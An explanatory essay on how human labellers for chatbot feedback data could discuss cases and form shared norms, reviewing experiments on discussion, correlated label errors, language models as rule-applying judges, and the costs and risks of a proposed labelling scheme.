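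OpenAssistant came closer to the work that labellers do for chatbots. In 2023 more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies, rated each other's messages and ranked competing replies to train an open chatbot. Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher and colleagues reported that the volunteers had produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and 461,000 ratings. People will evidently provide human feedback without pay, at least for a project whose results anyone can use. But in a survey of the contributors, nearly nine in ten were men and the median age was 26, so a company that wants to know what the public thinks couldn't rely on whoever volunteers.

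### When paid strangers discuss their answers

Most labellers are paid and don't know each other. In several experiments, researchers have asked people like them to discuss their disagreements. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to decide whether a sentence implied that someone had lived in a certain place. The rules are less obvious than they sound, since a national official counts as living in the country but a city official doesn't count as living in the city.

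Workers answered 23 difficult questions in three batches, with 9 to 16 people on each batch. They first answered alone, and then the software put pairs who disagreed into a chat. Their average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points. Twelve other workers read one argument that someone else had written against their answer instead of chatting, and their accuracy rose by 6.8 points. In a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, discussion raised the accuracy of another 12 people from 66.7% to 98.8%, but this test had no comparison group and the workers earned extra for a correct final answer.

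Chen and colleagues noticed in early trials that arguments worked better when they referred to the instructions, so they gave each rule a short name that workers could cite, much as Wikipedia editors type "WP:V". Workers used the names in 70% of discussions, but citing a rule had no clear effect on whether a pair reached agreement. When someone changed their answer, an argument about the particular sentence had usually convinced them.

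A norm can form only if people carry something over from one task to the next. After the discussions, workers answered a few new questions alone. Those who had chatted got 73.9% right, those who had read a written argument got 69.3%, and those who had done neither got 66.7%. The order is encouraging, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) found that discussion can make answers more accurate, but that groups were less likely to agree when members thought the definition was vague, the evidence was contradictory or the question was a matter of taste. In the study, paid workers took part under pseudonyms in groups of three. One task was to judge whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other was like the one in *Cicero*. The workers labelled alone, discussed each case in two rounds and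 then revised their answers privately. They could also mark a case as irresolvable.

Groups also agreed less often when everyone contributed equally than when one person did most of the talking. This could be because an easy case needs only one person to explain it, or because the others gave in. A firm that judged discussions by how often they ended in agreement would count both as successes.

Even projects that treat labelling as professional work rarely test properly whether discussion helps. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes five graduate students in political science who earned €25 an hour for labelling passages from citizen consultations. A third of the way through, four of them met to talk about difficult cases. Their median accuracy at classifying passages then rose from 63% to 77%, but the mean rose only from 64% to 66%. There was no comparison group, so either increase could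 have come from practice rather than discussion.

### Whose judgment should a label carry?

Norms about conduct, such as reading both answers and checking claims, differ from norms about judgment, such as what counts as biased. A company could want labellers to hold each other to careful work without wanting them to decide together what counts as biased. Coyne's distinction between extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence and exercising authority helps show when labellers should decide such questions.

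If labellers extend the designers' judgment, the designers can overrule them at any time. OpenAI's researchers openly described this arrangement in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were training the model towards their own preferences, and they answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Labellers in this role could help each other understand the instructions, but they would be doing the job badly if they rewrote the definition of "harmful", as the Wikibench editors rewrote "damaging".

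When labels are meant to be evidence of what people think, discussion among labellers can distort them. Suppose a company wants to know how many people would find a joke offensive, and the true figure is 30%. Out of 100 representative labellers working alone, about 30 will object. If the 100 discuss the joke first and most of the objectors change their minds, the company may conclude that hardly anyone would be offended. Coyne makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's early work on human feedback. Its researchers let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but also kept a Slack channel for hard cases, which mixed the researchers' judgments with the labellers'. He accepts that the channel may have been necessary in practice.

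Self-government fits the authority role best. Coyne describes labellers in this role as a kind of "mini-legislature". Their decisions count because of whom they represent, not because they are more likely to be right, and a legislature is supposed to debate. The table lists Coyne's example questions and the role he recommends for each. The last column is an inference from his argument.

| Question | Recommended role | What discussion among labellers would do |
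|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extending the designers' judgment | Clarify what the designers want |
| Has the chatbot given the correct dose of a medicine? | Evidence about a fact | Help if someone can show the right answer, but only after everyone has answered alone |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Evidence about public opinion | Distort the measurement |
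| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to comment? | Authority | Help the group reach a decision it can defend |

The authority role requires the labellers to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the company to agree to accept their decisions. No labelling community described here meets these conditions. Wikibench's editors volunteered, OpenAssistant's contributors were mostly young men, and data firms choose people for their skills. Even a random group would become less representative if some kinds of people left sooner than others. Long-serving members are therefore the wrong people to settle political questions for everyone else, even though they are the most useful for passing on norms of careful work.

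Coyne recommends separate labelling procedures for separate kinds of question. That seems right, though it costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of question when the answers conflict.

### What five labels are worth

A company asks several people the same question because their mistakes partly cancel out. This works less well if they make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two labellers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each label has variance σ², the variance of the average of n labels is

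σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of m independent labels has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent labels that n correlated ones are worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Labels collected | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between labellers' errors is ρ, a company can never get more information from their labels than from 1/ρ independent ones, however many it buys. If discussion raises ρ from 0.1 to 0.5, a thousand labellers provide about as much information as two independent labellers instead of ten.

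This is a serious objection to running labelling like Wikipedia, but it leaves out what people learn by talking. Suppose five labellers each have a 70% chance of being right. If they answer independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If they instead talk until they all agree, their shared answer must be right more than 84% of the time to beat the vote. An improvement as large as the one in *Cicero* would take them from 70% to about 87%, which is just enough.

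Discussion helps more when most people are fooled. If each labeller has only a 45% chance of being right, perhaps because the false answer sounds more confident, the majority of five will be right only 41% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure. One person who has checked the claim could correct the others, but only if they can hear the reason. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments in which anonymous participants influenced one another, even on purely logical questions, despite learning very little about each other. The group's accuracy depended heavily on how likely people were to be confidently wrong. This suggests that seeing other people's answers is not enough without their reasons.

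Keeping labellers apart prevents them from copying each other, but it doesn't correct errors they already share, such as being persuaded by a confident tone.

### Label first, discuss afterwards

The simplest compromise is for labellers to work alone first, then see each other's answers, discuss them and revise their own if they wish. The company keeps both sets of labels. It can use the originals to estimate what people think and the revised ones to settle questions that have a demonstrable answer.

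The order matters because people are easily swayed by an answer they have already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that when labellers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap between their labels and the model's rose by 40% or more. In *DeliChess* (2026), people labelling remarks from group discussions of chess puzzles matched a set of reference labels 65.4% of the time before seeing the reference, and 92.3% after seeing it and revising their answers. The second figure is almost no evidence of whether they would have reached those answers independently, as the paper notes.

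Wikibench only partly follows this order. Editors who label an edit while patrolling learn afterwards whether they disagree with the shared label. But if they open the page for an edit already in the collection, they can see everyone's labels and usernames before adding their own label. One participant worried that if the "big guys" labelled an edit one way, "maybe the small guys will follow". The software could easily hide the labels until each person had answered.

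That would stop labellers from influencing each other's answers to the same question, but their earlier discussions would still affect them. After six months of arguing about what counts as flattery, labellers will probably give similar answers to a new example even when they work alone. Norms are partly meant to produce this agreement. To find out whether the group had drifted from everyone else, a firm could give some of the same questions to people who had never joined its discussions.

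Keeping the original labels also preserves information that a single verdict would lose. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns that merging labels can reward a model as much for taking a firm position where people are split as where nearly everyone agrees. In Wikibench's data, edits were probably unclear when labellers disagreed with low confidence, while disagreement with high confidence more likely reflected a real difference of opinion. More discussion might resolve the unclear cases, but a company that pressed for agreement in the others would only hide the difference of opinion.

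### Could a model apply the rules instead?

A company could avoid turnover, boredom and cheating among labellers by having a language model apply the rules instead. Many already do something like this. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles. Coyne reports that early studies found that training on AI judgments worked about as well as training on human ones, or better, and cost much less.

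Wikipedia's neutrality policy is a useful test because it is public and detailed, and thousands of editors have applied it. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models 300 edits, half of them rejected by editors as biased and half the neutral rewrites. The best combination of model and instructions classified 64% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the text of the policy, or ten examples of editors' decisions, made no clear difference. GPT-3.5 tended to label too many edits as biased, and Mistral Medium too few.

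These results are out of date, because the best model tested was an early 2024 version of GPT-4 and current models are far more capable. The task was also harder than it looks. The editors' decisions dated from 2004 to 2019, while editors' understanding of neutrality was changing, so a model could apply the current norm perfectly and still disagree with a decision from 2006. People also find the task difficult. In a 2013 study that Ashkinaze and colleagues describe, people asked to find the biased word in a sentence succeeded only 37% of the time.

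In the same study, GPT-4 rewrote biased passages and removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made many changes unrelated to neutrality. Paid online workers still rated its versions as more neutral than the editors' 70% of the time. A model trained on those workers' preferences would learn to rewrite more than the editors want. Better models wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from asking people outside the community what the community's norm requires.

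More recent studies suggest that models work best alongside people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of relabelling pairs of answers that people had already judged. The table shows how often each method agreed with the original human labels.

| Who labelled | Uncontroversial pairs | Potentially controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without a model's help | 81% | 76% |
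| A model guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| A model guided by people, with examples retrieved for each case | 93% | 84% |

The examples seem to have helped a lot, whereas random examples did little in the neutrality test. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and models were different, but it fits how Wikipedia editors use past decisions alongside written policy. If the pattern holds, a community's archive of argued cases could help a model more than its list of rules. However, the percentages measure agreement with people, who can be wrong.

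Models can also discuss cases with each other. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of models rated papers separately and then deliberated. Their joint ratings were slightly closer to human reviewers' verdicts than the average of their opening ratings. But in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models that simulated discussions between two experts reached only about half of the real experts' conclusions, even when they started with the experts' own labels. When people persuade each other, they may use knowledge that never appears in the label. For example, a Wikibench participant in Singapore recognised that a picture of local coffee broke copyright because it showed a company logo, which another participant had missed.

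A model is also not a neutral stand-in for the public. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared models' comments on proposed US regulations with those that people and organisations had submitted. Most models systematically favoured the government's position, reproducing up to 68% of its claims but as few as 26% of those made by labour unions. Telling the models to adopt a persona didn't solve the problem. On questions that call for authority, a representative group of people could still write the rules and leave a model the repetitive work of applying them. Researchers have tried this under the name Collective Constitutional AI.

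### A scheme for one project

A data firm could combine these ideas with Wikipedia's practices. Suppose it hires 40 labellers for six months to compare a chatbot's answers to medical questions. Each labeller chooses one pseudonym and keeps it on later projects, so that colleagues can learn whose work to trust.

A labeller called Heron gets two answers, A and B, about whether a painkiller is safe in pregnancy. Heron checks them, chooses B and writes a one-line reason with a source. The software doesn't show what two other labellers chose until Heron has done this. If the three disagree, the firm pays them to discuss the case, after which each can revise their answer privately or mark the case as irresolvable. The discussion goes into an archive that all 40 labellers can search and cite. A newcomer can therefore see how colleagues work and what they object to, the two things people need to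 know to follow a norm.

If a reviewer rejects Heron's work, Heron gets a reason and can appeal to three labellers chosen by lot from those not involved in the case. The firm agrees in advance to accept their decision on whether Heron worked honestly, though not necessarily on which answer is better. Eight of the 40 labellers have contracts that outlast the project. These eight teach newcomers and move together to the next project, but have no special power over appeals.

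Parts of this scheme have been tested, though mostly over short periods and on people with different jobs.

| Part of the scheme | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Pseudonyms that last | Supported by theory and by Wikipedia's experience. Schaekermann and colleagues' workers had pseudonyms, but only for a few hours |
| Labelling alone, then discussing | Tested on paid online workers, whose accuracy rose within a session |
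| Reasons that colleagues can read | Wikibench's editors used them for a week. Nobody has tested whether they make new labellers more careful |
| Paid time for discussion | Part of several experiments, but not compared with unpaid discussion |
| Appeals to other labellers | Wikipedia has appeals to people outside the original decision. Not tested among labellers |
| A long-serving core | Wikipedia has one. Not tested among labellers |
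| All of these together | Not tested |

### What it would cost

Discussing every comparison would take labellers a lot of time, but three labellers who agree have little to discuss. If any two agree with probability a, all three agree with probability (3a − 1)/2. The three would therefore split on 36% of comparisons at the 76% agreement rate that OpenAI reported, and on about 56% at Anthropic's 63%.

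Labelling 1,000 comparisons costs $4,500 if three people each spend six minutes on every comparison at $15 an hour. In *Cicero*, a discussion took each worker an average of 225 seconds, including waiting for the other person to reply. At that speed, discussing every comparison the labellers disagreed on would add about $1,000 at the higher agreement rate and $1,600 at the lower one, or between 23% and 35%. But those workers were discussing single sentences. If a chatbot's medical answers took 15 minutes to discuss, the extra cost at the higher agreement rate would be about $4,000, nearly doubling the total.

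Chen and colleagues themselves thought that discussion was probably unnecessary for most training data, because a company could get more from buying extra labels, even careless ones. This objection is strong when labellers' errors are unrelated, but weaker when labellers all tend to prefer a confidently stated falsehood, because extra labels would repeat the mistake. A firm could therefore reserve discussion for the comparisons most likely to involve shared errors and for the questions it uses to test models.

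A labelling project could also pay a few workers to discuss examples, then share the results with everyone else. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes an experiment that paid workers $20 for an hour of discussing and labelling examples, then turned their discussions into guidelines for other workers. The researchers provided these guidelines, or extra context, for the items where each seemed most likely to help. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, disagreement fell by 22% when people rated how similar two words were, and by 11% when they rated how toxic online comments were. Written guidelines are easy to copy, but people who only read them don't get to know each other, so the method may spread a standard without creating a community that upholds it.

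### Secrecy and cheating

AI companies don't want competitors to learn what their unreleased models do badly, and conversations with real users may contain private information. Labellers' reasons would therefore have to stay inside the project. This needn't prevent a norm from forming, because labellers mainly need to see each other's conduct, and they have all signed the same confidentiality agreement. But it would exclude outsiders who might notice if something went wrong. A firm could publish some old cases after releasing the model and removing anything private, or let an independent auditor read the archive.

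A labeller could cheat by giving the archive of good reasons to a chatbot and asking for something similar. Chen and colleagues discouraged cheating by disabling copy and paste and setting a minimum length for answers, which may have been enough in 2018. Today a chatbot could write the reason and then defend it in the discussion. Colleagues who had worked with Heron for months might notice a sudden change of style, but if a labeller had used a chatbot from the start, they would have none of that labeller's own writing to compare.

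The signs that reviewers use to detect AI can stay secret even if the reasons for labels don't. The appeal panel could see the signs, while the accused labeller would see which pieces of work were in question and explain how they had done them. This would be fairer than a letter that mentions only "authenticity". But if reviewers suspected 110 people out of 1,000, as in the earlier example where 8% used AI, a one-hour hearing for each before three panel members would take 330 paid hours of the panel's time. In that example, 46 of the 110 were innocent. Panel members would also learn the signs, and some might pass them on.

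### Who would control it?

Labellers who can talk to each other may also agree on norms that the firm doesn't want. In 1931 and 1932, researchers watched a group of men wiring telephone equipment at the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago. The men had settled on a fair day's output, and they mocked or hit colleagues who did much more. These paid workers had created and enforced a norm, but it limited output, probably because they feared that faster work would lead to lower rates or lost jobs. Labellers whose firm had restarted a project at lower pay would have similar reasons to limit their effort, and they might use their discussion time to agree on how little checking they could do without being penalised.

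The long-serving core could become a closed circle, as the administrators did on the Croatian Wikipedia. Choosing appeal panels by lot makes this harder, because the core can't fill them with friends. But if its members train every newcomer, they can still teach everyone the same mistake. Occasionally comparing the project's labels with those of outside labellers would help to reveal such mistakes, provided the core didn't choose the outsiders.

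A more likely danger is that the firm keeps control and only appears to share it. It writes the contracts, pays the core labellers and can end the project. Coyne warns of something like "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its labellers as independent judges while making the important decisions itself, and so seems less responsible for what its model does. Publishing how many appeals labellers win, and how often the firm overrules their decisions, would make this harder to hide. The remaining labellers would learn more from seeing the firm end a project soon after losing an important appeal than from anything in the archive.
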